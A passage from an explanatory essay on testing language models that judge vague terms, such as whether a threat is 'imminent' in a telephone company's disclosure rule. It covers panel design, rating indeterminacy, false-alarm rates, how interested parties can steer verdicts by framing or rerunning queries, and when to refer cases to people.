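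The choice of panel can change the result. *Prompting from the bench* describes a study in which Martínez compared how judges, lawyers, laypeople and language models answered questions of ordinary meaning from decided US cases. The three human groups' answers did not match one another well, so a model that agrees with one group will disagree with another.

The panel also has to be large enough to reveal disagreement. If 30% of people would say no in a case, three members picked at random will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the company will mistake a disputed case for a clear one. Ten members would be unanimous about 3% of the time. With 30 members, the margin of error on the share who say yes is at most about 18 percentage points, which is small enough to tell an even split from near-agreement.

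### Letting members accept more than one answer

Keeping every answer doesn't help much if the question forces people to hide what they think. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare two ways of asking. Under forced choice, each person picks one answer. Under what they call response set elicitation, each person marks every answer that is reasonable. The difference matters because very different panels can produce the same forced choices, as in this invented example:

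| Panel of ten | Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | When forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Tolerant | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 yes, 4 no |

Either verdict will seem wrong to some members of the divided panel, but nobody on the tolerant panel would object to either one. The company needs to know which panel it has, and the last column doesn't show this.

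To compare a model with the panel, the company can ask the model the same question several times, also letting it mark every reasonable answer. It then has two numbers for the model and two for the panel: the share of replies that accept yes and the share that accept no. One measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend is the squared distance between them, averaged over all cases:

$$d = (m_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{yes}})^2 + (m_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{no}})^2$$

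where $m$ stands for the model's shares and $h$ for the panel's. Suppose that in ten runs on Tuesday's call the model accepts yes nine times and no three times. Its distance from the divided panel, whose shares are 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.10. Its distance from the tolerant panel, whose shares are both 1, is 0.50, mostly because the model so often rejects an answer that every member accepts.

If the builder can still change the question, a simpler solution is to add a "maybe" option and instruct everyone to choose it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. A forced choice among the three answers then gives the same information as marking every reasonable one. The telephone company's question already allows the answer "unclear: the definition does not settle it", so the company only has to tell the panel to use it when both verdicts are reasonable. Otherwise, a member who finds both reasonable may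 still pick the one he slightly prefers. The panel also needs the other kind of "unclear", for cases where a fact is missing. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), a forerunner of the work by Guerdan and colleagues, similarly distinguishes an instruction that lacks context from a concept that is poorly defined.

People also make mistakes, which can look like disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues separate the influences on a forced choice with the formula

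$$O = F(E\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ lists the shares of people who would accept only yes, only no or both if they read carefully. $E$ describes how lapses of attention change what they mark, and $F$ describes how they pick one of the answers they marked when they have to choose. The company can get some idea of $E$ by including a few calls twice. If a member accepts only yes for a call on Monday and only no for the same call a week later, the change suggests a lapse of attention rather than a principled disagreement.

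### How much a forced choice can mislead

A forced choice between reasonable verdicts matters most when people and models make it for different reasons. Suppose everyone on the panel rates both verdicts on a call as reasonable, and the model does too. When each must choose one, the people choose yes because a life may be at stake, and the model chooses no because its evidence is thin. Their recorded agreement is zero, even though they assessed the case the same way.

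In their first version, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models judge whether texts were toxic. The model that the usual validation methods ranked best performed 34% worse than the model their own method selected. A later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), extended the test to eight models and 11 rating tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or agrees with its source. The researchers ran each model ten times on every item, under both ways of asking, and estimated

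$$\beta = P(\text{accepts the positive answer} \mid \text{chose the negative one})$$

for each model and task. On fluency, $\beta$ ranged from 0.10 for one model to 0.53 for another. The second model, when it called a text not fluent, would have accepted "fluent" about half the time.

Rankings of the models could then be badly wrong. On fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one common measure of agreement with forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet best estimated how many texts were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. This is one of the worse examples, and on another task the usual method picked the right model. These models are long out of date, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age.

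A larger reservation is that the human half of the comparison is partly simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so nobody knew which other answers the people would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried a range of $\beta$ values for the people, taken from those they had measured in the models, and found that the usual measures did worse as $\beta$ rose. The study shows how large the error could be if people are as tolerant as the models, but not how tolerant people are.

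The company can find that out cheaply for its own question. In the simulations, 100 ratings that included both a forced choice and a full set of acceptable answers were enough to select models almost as well as complete data. Suppose the company has a pile of old yes-or-no ratings and collects 100 such pairs. Members chose no in 60 of them, and in 18 of those 60 they also marked yes as acceptable, so $\beta$ is 0.3. On an old call where 40% of people chose yes, the estimated share who would accept yes is

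$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

If the company counts a call as a threat when at least half of the panel accepts yes, this correction changes the call from a no to a yes. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff as a policy decision, so the company could equally choose a quarter or three quarters. The correction assumes that $\beta$ is the same for every call, which is unlikely. For example, hardly anyone who says no about a man in prison abroad would also accept yes. The company should therefore draw its 100 pairs from calls like the ones it wants to correct.

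### A comparison on 138 insurance disputes

The closest evidence on vague words in rules comes from the 2026 version of *Prompting from the bench*, by Purushothama, Min and colleagues. They used 138 short scenarios modelled on real insurance policies. In one, a car policy covers "accessories", and the driver's GPS unit breaks in a minor accident. Another team had already put the scenarios to more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States. About 30 people judged each scenario, and they could answer yes, no or "can't decide".

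Purushothama and colleagues gave 15 models the same scenarios in nine question formats, without changing the content. In the simplest format, they asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". In others, they reversed the order of the two words, asked whether he was *not* covered, asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or offered two lettered options. One of the models was GPT-4. The other fourteen were open models with up to 70 billion parameters, many with little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose such models to test a claim by Judge Newsom and others that exposure to vast amounts of ordinary writing equips a model to report what words ordinarily mean.

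Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario produced the same judgment in all nine formats. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a question like "do you disagree that John is not covered?" would confuse many people too. The human study did not vary the format this way, so it offers no comparison. But even without the four most disruptive formats, the judgments agreed across the other five for only a third of the items.

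To compare the models with the people, the researchers subtracted the probability that a model gave to "not covered" from the probability it gave to "covered" for each scenario. They then tested how well this difference predicted the share of people who had said "covered". They report $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in people's answers that a straight line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

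| Model, in its best format | $R^2$ | Matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, trained to follow instructions | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B, trained to follow instructions | 0.27 | 69% |
| Always "covered" | none | 61% |

No other model had an $R^2$ above 0.25. These figures overstate how well the models match people, because each comes from the best-fitting of nine formats, and the researchers set the line between "covered" and "not covered" when they already had the human answers.

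GPT-4's answers were also more extreme than people's. According to the fitted line, about 83% of people on average answered "covered" when GPT-4 put all its probability on that answer, and about 30% did when it put all its probability on "not covered". A builder who read these probabilities as confidence, which the researchers warn against, would conclude that many disputed cases were settled.

GPT-4's most striking miss involved a policy that covers damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". A sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. The prompt had told the model to consider how ordinary speakers understand "internal source", and a bathtub arguably is one. The people may have focused on the word "water" instead, since paint is not water. If so, part of the gap comes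 from how the question was put, so a builder has good reason to give the panel and the model identical text.

The particular models in these studies are now out of date. Purushothama and colleagues report a follow-up by Petersen and others, who collected new human judgments on similar material and tested GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 gave fairly consistent answers across formats, but they still did not correspond closely to people's. A newer model can therefore pass the self-consistency tests and still disagree with the panel, so the company has to run both the self-consistency tests and the comparison with the panel.

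### Reporting clear and borderline cases separately

In Martínez's study, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of all items, and on 83% once borderline items, those without a clear majority, were excluded. He concluded that, under controlled conditions, models can track the public's consensus at least as reliably as the court does. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no trustworthy sign of when it has erred. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Martínez compares the model with courts, which also miss the public's view, while his critics ask whether the model is good enough to rely on.

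A single percentage doesn't help with either question as much as a table would. Suppose the telephone company puts 100 calls to a panel of 30, letting members mark every answer they accept, and gets these invented results:

| What the panel accepts | Calls | Model: yes | Model: no | Model: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all accept only yes | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearly all accept only no | 66 | 2 | 62 | 2 |
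| Most accept both | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Members disagree | 15 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

The top two rows contain the clear cases, where the model can be right or wrong. It is right on 71 of 76 calls, wrongly answers "unclear" on two, and makes outright errors on three. The company should read those three calls closely, especially the one where nearly everybody saw a threat and the model did not.

The nine calls on which most members accept both answers need no correction, although the company may want the model to answer "unclear" more often. The bottom row, which is the most informative, contains the 15 calls on which the members disagree with one another. The model answers yes on 11 of them, so it usually gives the same answer as the members who would disclose. These answers are not errors, because the members have no agreed answer. The company may be happy with this pattern, but the company should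 decide that. Scoring the model's accuracy against a majority vote would have hidden the pattern.

### When real threats are rare

For clear cases, the company can go on to work out how often the agent will disclose an address without good reason. The answer depends heavily on how rare threats are. Suppose it tries out a cheaper model on 10,000 past requests, of which 100 involve a real threat. The model catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 5% of the other requests. That gives 90 true alarms and, because 5% of 9,900 is 495, far more false ones. The share of alarms that are justified is

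$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%$$

In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests are threats, the model catches a share $s$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the justified share is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The model is right on 9,495 of the 10,000 requests, or about 95%, but a program that always said no would be right on 99%. A balanced test set also hides the problem, because if half of the test calls were threats, about 95% of the same model's alarms would be correct.

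Catching more threats barely improves the figure, while reducing false alarms improves it a great deal:

| Threats caught | Other requests wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The ranking of the rules determines how much harm a false alarm does, so the more power a rule has to override others, the lower the false-alarm rate its trigger needs. A request wrongly attributed to the operator can't release a personal record, because rule 1 overrides rule 3, but a false alarm about a threat triggers rule 2, which overrides rule 1. If the 10,000 requests resemble the company's earlier month, in which about nine in ten requests without a threat concerned personal data, the 495 false alarms would release about 445 personal records that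 rule 1 was meant to protect.

Someone who thinks that one prevented killing outweighs several needless disclosures might accept that only 15% of disclosures are justified, at least if the police handle the addresses with care. But the company should know that it is making this trade-off, and it can't tell this from the figure "90% of threats caught".

The calculation also assumes that somebody can say which 100 requests involve a real threat. Suppose the panel finds that 100 requests clearly involve a threat, 9,500 clearly do not and 400 are borderline, and that the model flags half of the borderline ones. It now raises 90 alarms that are clearly right, 475 that are clearly wrong and 200 that are disputed. If every borderline request counts as a threat, 38% of the alarms are justified, and if none does, 12% are. A larger sample would not close that gap, because it comes from the meaning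 of "imminent". The company can state error rates for the 9,600 clear requests, and for the other 400 it should report how the model's answers compare with the panel's.

### Whether the model should settle the dispute at all

A more basic objection to having a model decide borderline cases is that its definite answer removes a dispute people ought to have. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) makes this objection. It defines ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one answer when a term has several legitimate readings or no sharp boundary, bypassing the deliberation and contest through which people usually settle such questions. In 2023 an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand, so its staff had less occasion to argue about what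 the phrase should cover.

The objection rests on the claim that uncertainty about a word is useful. One example is a style of street design that removes many markings and signals. Some evidence suggests that drivers on these streets slow down and have fewer accidents, because they have to watch the people around them and work out what is safe. Another example comes from researchers who sort interview material into themes. They often put awkward passages in a temporary "miscellaneous" pile and return to them later, which can lead them to revise the themes. A model that immediately assigns every passage to a theme leaves no such pile.

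Gur-Arieh and colleagues list several kinds of damage, three of which would apply to the telephone company. When the model answers a borderline case with a plain "yes", the case no longer looks borderline, and the value judgment behind the answer looks like a neutral finding. An early answer can also become the standard for later cases. If the company used this year's verdicts as examples in next year's prompt, the model's first guesses about doubtful threats would become policy without anyone having adopted them.

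One reply is that somebody has to decide. The brother comes home on Friday, and withholding the address while people deliberate is itself a decision that could be fatal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one reading to be useful, and they object only where this leads to the kinds of harm they list. The need to decide justifies giving an answer tonight, but not treating that answer as the meaning of the word from now on. Appeal courts make this distinction when they publish a dissent alongside a binding decision, and the company can likewise send the address while recording that people would disagree about the decision.

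Officials also settle vague terms every day. Without the agent, the shift supervisor would have judged the threat alone, in a few minutes, and might have left no record of his reasons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues anticipate this objection and point to three differences. Models are cheap and always available, so one tendency affects a vast number of cases. People tend to treat a model's polished output as final, whereas a colleague's opinion might start a conversation. And institutions have recognisable procedures, with named people whose decisions others can appeal.

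The point about scale is the strongest. Twenty supervisors will interpret the rule differently, and their disagreements bring doubtful cases to somebody's attention, whereas one model brings the same tendency to every call. A customer might reply that twenty interpretations are worse than one, because whether his address is disclosed then depends on who was on shift. The point about procedure compares the way companies now tend to use models with human institutions at their best. The supervisor has no appeal court above him either. If the company publishes its definition, names the person responsible for it and lets customers challenge a disclosure, the model's decisions will be easier to contest than the supervisor's were.

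The objection is therefore strongest against a system that discards the disagreement, since a panel at least measures it. But panel members have to judge independently for the spread of their votes to be meaningful, so they never hear one another's reasons, and hearing reasons is much of what Gur-Arieh and colleagues want to protect. After the vote, the company could bring the members together to argue about the 15 calls that divided them, then have them mark those calls again. If one side persuades the other, the company can add the winning reason to its definition, but whoever is responsible for rule 2 has to choose when the members remain split.

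## Testing whether interested parties can steer the verdict

The tests so far cover accidental changes in the verdict, but the people who supply the facts often want a particular answer. A caller with a grudge may want police sent to a customer's home, a supervisor may want an address released, and the customer may later want to show that the disclosure was wrong. None of them can change the priority rules, but they may still be able to influence the verdict by choosing which facts to report and how to describe them. If they have some control over the question, they can word it to favor the answer they want. If they can ask more than once, they can try different models, prompts or repeated runs until they get that answer.

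### Why the pressure falls on one predicate

Suppose a supervisor at the telephone company wants to release a customer's address for a reason unrelated to danger. The operator's request alone isn't enough to release a personal record, so the supervisor has to change the verdict on one of the two pivotal predicates. Since it is hard to argue that an address is not personal data, it would be much easier to argue that something in the customer's file amounts to an imminent threat, which is all that the top-ranked rule requires.

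An outside caller has to convince the model that a threat is imminent, because without a request from the operator nothing else creates a duty to disclose. The customer in Tuesday's case wants his address withheld, so he needs the model to decide that no threat is imminent. Everyone who cares about the outcome therefore has a reason to influence how the model interprets "imminent", and the higher a rule ranks, the more they gain by influencing whether it applies.

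### The same facts in a different tone

Tuesday's caller could report the threat calmly or in tears, mention it first or last, and call the customer "my neighbour" or "that drunk". The earlier test of innocent rewordings measured how often such changes alter the verdict. With interested parties, the direction also matters, because a caller can exploit a change that reliably pushes verdicts towards "yes" but not one that pushes them equally in both directions.

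To test for this, the company can take its 40 doubtful threats, write two versions of each transcript that differ in one feature and report the same facts, and compare the majority verdicts over five runs. These are invented results:

| Difference between the versions | No becomes yes | Yes becomes no |
|---|---|---|
| None (a fresh set of runs) | 2 | 2 |
| Calm caller, then frightened caller | 9 | 1 |
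| Threat reported last, then first | 3 | 2 |
| Customer employed, then unemployed | 4 | 3 |

Fear changed ten verdicts, nine of them to "yes". If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The customer's job changed seven verdicts in no clear direction, not many more than the four that changed on a plain rerun. This doesn't prove that the job has no effect, because even if unemployment changed the verdict in one doubtful case in 20, a sample of 40 would have about a 13% chance of including none of those cases.

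The company has to decide in advance which features should make no difference. A caller's fear seems to be one of them. It could be evidence that the threat is real, but the company's question includes an example in which the answer is "yes" although the caller doubts that the man means it. If her doubt doesn't prevent a "yes", it would be odd for her fear to produce one. A history of violence is relevant to the risk, so it doesn't belong in a test of irrelevant traits.

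*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) applies this kind of swap to sentencing. One test varies how virtuous the victim seems, and others vary the prestige of a person's occupation, employer or credentials. Liu keeps everything else in the case the same and measures the percentage difference in the outcome. The cases came from earlier studies, so Liu altered them to prevent the models from recalling them from training. The company should take the same precaution with any threat that has been in the news.

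Swapping the parties' names can change how readily a model commits to an answer, even though the names have no bearing on what the contract means. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, gave models a dispute over the prenuptial agreement of Jennie and Mark Famiglio and then swapped the spouses' names. GPT-4 models answered at once, instead of equivocating, in about 20% of cases with the names one way round and 50% with them swapped. The article is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which version.

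### Whether people are easier to sway

A model that reacts to irrelevant facts might still be an improvement on the supervisor. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

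Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. In the earlier experiment, law students had shown the same pattern and professional judges the opposite. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to behave more like the judges. A Washington Post column, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges may be either fallible or wiser than the model.

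For the telephone company the choice is easier. Sympathy for the customer or his brother has no bearing on whether the police have time to get a court order, so a judge who let it affect the answer would be wrong. But the experiment covers only one case, one kind of portrayal and a model from 2024. GPT-4o was also among the models whose willingness to commit changed with the spouses' names. A model can ignore a sympathetic life story and still react to a detail nobody tested, so the company needs results for its own question and its current model. It should also give some of the paired transcripts to its human panel, with each member seeing only one version of a call. If the frightened version changes people's answers as much as it changes the model's, replacing the model with a supervisor would not help.

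### Two honest accounts of one event

A party can sway the verdict more by leaving out facts than by changing the tone. Suppose that before every visit for ten years, the customer in Tuesday's case has sworn to kill his brother, but he has never touched him. The caller could leave this out, while the customer would make it most of his account. Both accounts could be entirely true, and a careful reader could still reasonably reach a different verdict on each.

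To measure the effect, the company can take 20 past calls for which it later learned the full story. One person writes the account that the caller would give, and another writes the customer's. Both may omit facts and choose their words, but neither may invent anything. Suppose the model gives the same verdict on both accounts for 12 of the calls, but for the other eight its verdict is "yes" on the caller's account and "no" on the customer's. A third person then reduces the accounts of those eight calls to plain lists of the facts they contain. If the verdicts still differ for six of the eight, the choice of facts explains those six, and the wording probably explains the other two.

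Improving the prompt can help with those two at most. In the other six, the model may have judged both accounts correctly, and the problem is the information it was given. The company's question restricts the model to the transcript, and the customer is not on the line, so in practice the agent hears the side that wants disclosure. The best remedy is for staff to ask every caller the same questions, including whether the person has made such threats before and where he is now. This makes it harder for a caller to leave out an awkward fact, but a caller can still lie, and no test of the model's wording would reveal that. A party might also include text written solely to mislead the judge model, which is a security problem that a better definition won't solve.

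### Slanting the question

Whoever words the question can influence every case at once, as the one-sided corrections to the Veterans Affairs prompt did, and the influence may not be visible. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tried to get opposite answers from a model with questions that a judge could print in an opinion without embarrassment. They started from questions that Judge Newsom had asked chatbots in the robbery case about "physically restrained" and in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), which concerned whether a policy that covered landscaping applied to a man who had installed an in-ground trampoline.

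They used Ministral 8B, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.1. They also fixed the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, so that others could reproduce the answers exactly.

| Question | Ministral's answer |
|---|---|
| Is installing an in-ground trampoline "landscaping"? | It can be, though "hardscaping" is more accurate |
| The same, followed by "If not, what would you call it?" | Not typically |
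| What is the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained"? | Held back by physical force or means |
| In ordinary English, what kinds of meanings are associated with the phrase "physically restrained"? | Six meanings, one of them emotional or psychological |

The trampoline result is more troubling because a few added words turned a qualified "yes" into a "no". Waldon and colleagues call the addition neutral, which is debatable because "if not" suggests a "no" and might influence people too. The other contrast is weaker evidence because a question that asks for several kinds of meaning will produce a list, and the list still began with physical means.

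Waldon and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept, limited to two phrases and one small model, with one answer to each question. It can't show how often rewording a question reverses the answer, because they adjusted the questions until they got a reversal. But an interested party would do the same, so the exercise does show what such a party could achieve, at least with a model of this kind.

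One defence is to ask the question in many ways and report all the answers. Arbel and Hoffman, who favour using language models to interpret contracts, tried this in *Generative Interpretation* (2024) on a dispute over Duke Ellington's royalties. The question was whether "other affiliates" in his 1961 contract with a record company included affiliates the company acquired later. They put 20 versions of the question to three models, ten times each. The most common answer was that later affiliates were included, although New York's highest court had found that the contract unambiguously excluded them.

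Two hundred answers per model are stronger evidence than one, but GPT-4 wrote all 20 versions of the question from a single original. As Arbel and Hoffman state it, the original question was whether the term "naturally" includes only existing affiliates or "potentially" encompasses later ones. It is easier to agree that a term potentially covers later affiliates than that it naturally covers only existing ones. If the 20 versions kept that contrast, collecting more answers did not remove the slant.

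The telephone company would do better to have opposing sides write the versions of the question. An advocate for people under threat and an advocate for customers' privacy could each write the question they consider fair, and the company could run both on the 40 doubtful calls. If the verdicts agree on 31, the other nine show what the two sides disagree about, and the company can settle that openly in its definition.

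### Picking the answer afterwards

A party that can't influence the facts or the question may still be able to ask again. Suppose the supervisor can choose among several approved models and wordings, and 30% of these settings give a "yes" on a particular borderline call. If a share $q$ of settings gives the wanted answer, the chance of getting it at least once in $k$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

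With $q = 0.3$ and $k = 5$, the chance of at least one "yes" is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. The supervisor stops at the first "yes" and files only that answer, so a reader of the file sees one model, one reasonable question and one clear answer. The customer's lawyer can use the same method to get a "no", since five tries produce at least one 99.8% of the time.

| Settings that give the wanted answer | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries |
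|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

The formula assumes that the tries are independent. Very similar wordings tend to produce the same answer, so five of them count as fewer than five independent tries. Someone who wants a particular answer will therefore look for settings that differ from one another.

To prevent this steering, the company should choose the model, the prompt, the number of runs and the method of combining answers before the call comes in. If it draws five settings in the same way and takes the majority answer, the same model has about a 16% chance of answering "yes" on this call, compared with 83% when the supervisor may pick the answer. Anyone who reruns a case should have to file every answer. The company should also specify when a rerun is allowed, for example when the caller rings back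 with a new fact.

The 30% is invented, but real figures can be close to it. Waldon and colleagues describe a test in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT 100 times whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered "yes" 68 times. Another 18 answers said that it could be, though not in the traditional sense, and 14 attached conditions. An insurer looking for a qualified answer to quote would have had about an 85% chance of getting one within five tries.

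Changing the model can have a larger effect. The Famiglios' agreement set Jennie's payment by the number of full years they had been married when "a" petition for divorce was filed. She filed after seven years, withdrew the petition, and filed again after ten. The first date entitled her to $2.7 million and the second to $4.2 million. Arbel and Hoffman looked at the probabilities that an OpenAI model gave to the words "first" and "second" as it answered, and "second" was more than 100 times as likely. When Grimmelman and colleagues repeated the query on a later version of the model, "first" was more than twice as likely. Jennie's lawyer would cite one model and Mark's the other. (The Florida court chose the first date.)

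Grimmelman and colleagues also posed the question as multiple choice, and most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 preferred option A, whichever date it stood for. Agreement between those models would have looked like confirmation, but it reflected only the order of the options. These models have since been superseded, and Purushothama and colleagues report a follow-up in which GPT-5 was fairly consistent across question formats. An interested party therefore has fewer ways to get the answer it wants from GPT-5, but it can still choose a different model.

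### Whether a fixed question constrains anyone

*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) argues that these choices can't be eliminated. A word's meaning depends on its context, so anyone who asks a model about a word must decide how much context to supply, and that decision can settle the answer. The paper's example is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 law against discrimination "because of" sex protects gay and transgender employees. The majority reasoned from the words and held that it does. A dissenting justice objected that hardly anyone in 1964 would have read the law that way. A judge asking a model this question would first have to decide whether to include the attitudes of 1964 in the prompt, which is the point the justices disagreed on.

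Pruss and Allen then suppose that all judges agree to use the same prompt and model. They accept that this might make rulings more consistent. But they argue that it would only move the subjective choices to the developers who selected the training data and designed the model, and that those choices are harder to see. Without such an agreement, they expect judges to shop among models and prompts as they now shop among dictionaries.

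Arbel and Hoffman accept that no prompt is neutral, but they point out that lawyers' briefs and jury instructions frame questions too. They argue that nobody can see which other dictionaries a judge consulted and rejected before citing one, whereas if a judge discloses the model version and the exact prompts, a critic can run them again and try other wordings. They consider this more replicable than any rival method, and they propose that parties to a contract should be able to name the model in advance.

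Some evidence suggests that a model narrows the range of outcomes. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional criminal cases varied significantly less than those of 123 retired judges. But low variation under fixed conditions helps little if someone can choose the conditions after seeing the answers.

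Disclosure alone doesn't prevent someone from trying several prompts and reporting only the one that gives the answer they want. Readers of a published prompt can't see which others were discarded, just as readers of a dictionary citation can't see which other dictionaries were passed over, and there are far more possible prompts than dictionaries. Arbel and Hoffman's proposal to name the model in a contract is therefore stronger than their proposal to disclose it in a judgment, because the parties to a contract choose the model before they know whom it will favour.

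The telephone company can avoid tailoring the question to a particular person more easily than a court can. A judge usually writes the question after reading the facts of the case. The company asks the same question about thousands of calls, so it can write the question before any of them take place. Pruss and Allen are right that writing it still takes judgment. That judgment can't target an individual, but it can still disadvantage a group, for instance if the model is more likely to classify speech as threatening in one dialect than in another. The company needs the swap tests to detect this.

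Pruss and Allen also hold that a judge may treat a model's account of the word "vehicle" as flawed evidence, but must never let the model decide whether a parent with a pushchair broke the ban on vehicles. The telephone company's model makes this kind of decision. Their main reason is that a judge has a constitutional duty to decide the case. A company has no such duty, but their worry about hidden choices still applies to it.

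A fixed question also needs a model that stays available. By the time Grimmelman and colleagues checked the Famiglio result, OpenAI had withdrawn the model that Arbel and Hoffman used, so nobody could rerun the original query. Waldon and colleagues recommend open models partly for this reason, since the other side can then query the same model under the same conditions. If the company relies on a commercial model, the supplier will eventually force it to choose another. The company should choose by testing the candidates on calls its panel has already judged, before anyone tries them on an open complaint.

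## Deciding which cases go to a person

Tests can show how often the telephone company's model is likely to be wrong, but not which of next month's verdicts will be wrong. The company can have staff decide some requests, but having them read all 1,000 a month would defeat the purpose of the agent. A request is worth referring to staff when the verdict is doubtful and a different verdict could change what the agent does.

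### Running the rules both ways

The reasoner can check exactly whether a doubt matters. When the model answers "unclear", the reasoner runs the rules once with the predicate true and once with it false. If both runs give the same outcome, the agent acts on it, and if they differ, a person decides. This is the flip test for pivotal predicates, applied while the request is waiting. For an unclear threat it gives four results:

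| Personal data | Operator asks | If there is a threat | If there is none | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | must disclose | must not disclose | yes |
| yes | no | must disclose | must not disclose | yes |
| no | yes | must disclose | must disclose | no |
| no | no | must disclose | no conclusion | depends on the cost |

Tuesday's call belongs in the top row, so a person has to judge the threat. In the third row, the operator might be asking for a shop's opening hours, which the agent can send without anyone deciding what "imminent" means. In the bottom row, the outcomes differ, but sending a record that isn't personal does little harm, so the company could decide in advance to send it.

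If several predicates are unclear, the reasoner has to run every combination, or $2^k$ runs for $k$ predicates. Suppose the operator asks for a record and the model is unsure both about the threat and about whether the record is personal. Three of the four runs require disclosure, but that isn't a reason to disclose, because the combinations may not be equally likely. The reviewer can still see from the runs that the case is settled if the record isn't personal, and checking that is probably easier than judging the threat.

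The reviewer should answer the question about the threat, not decide whether to send the address. The reasoner can then apply the company's priorities to the answer as usual. A reviewer who decides the outcome may weigh privacy a second time, or ignore it.

The company also has to decide what the agent does while it waits for a person to answer. The agent can't take back an address once it has sent it, so waiting an hour or two is usually better, but not if the man is already outside the door. For threats about the same night, the company therefore needs someone on duty who answers within minutes, and a stated default in case nobody does.

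### More than two possibilities

Some vague concepts have degrees. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which one program can have several consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. A thief who snatches a bag commits snatch theft if he uses force only on the bag, and robbery if he is violent towards its owner. The distinction depends partly on how tightly the bag adheres to the owner's body. Nobody can measure this objectively, so the program has several levels of adherence and produces one answer set for each.

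New evidence then rules out some levels. In the paper's example, a photograph shows a gap between a handbag and its owner's waist. The printed rule for this photograph excludes levels below 2. This seems backwards, because a gap should exclude the tight levels, and elsewhere the paper puts a pair of tightly attached earrings at level 4.

Dovier and colleagues suggest that people can accept a conclusion that holds in every answer set, while one that holds in only a few may need further analysis. But the number of answer sets depends on the levels the builder chose, so it is not a probability. If tight adherence points to robbery, splitting "tight" into three levels would triple the number of answer sets that contain robbery without any new evidence.

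The telephone company can use the same method on its court-order definition of "imminent". An order takes two to four days, and on Tuesday the brother's return is three days away. The police will have a day left if the order takes two days, but they will not have it in time if it takes four. Before asking anyone to interpret "too little time", the company can call the court and ask how long the order will take.

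The Italian program also marks cases in which the law is contradictory. A higher court ruled in 2008 that neck pain is an illness, and a lower court ruled in 2022 that it is only pain. The later ruling prevails under one legal maxim and the higher court's ruling under another, so the program reports a contradiction. Such a case needs to go to someone with the authority to change the rules, because a shift reviewer can only settle facts.

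### Signs that a case is borderline

Running the rules both ways helps only if the verdict has already been marked as doubtful. The model's own "unclear" is the easiest signal to get, but models can miss borderline cases. In the company's panel test, the members disagreed or accepted both answers on 24 of the 100 calls, and the model answered "unclear" on only three of those 24.

An early attempt to get this signal from a model did badly. Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, on eight decisions of the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, that turned on how to read a legal text. For each case he gave the model 100 paraphrases of the legal question and asked for a number from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". He weighted the possible numbers by the probability the model gave them, and took a middling average to mean that the model found the text ambiguous.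 The result differed from the majority's finding in four of the eight cases. (One sentence in the article counts five matches, but its table shows four.)

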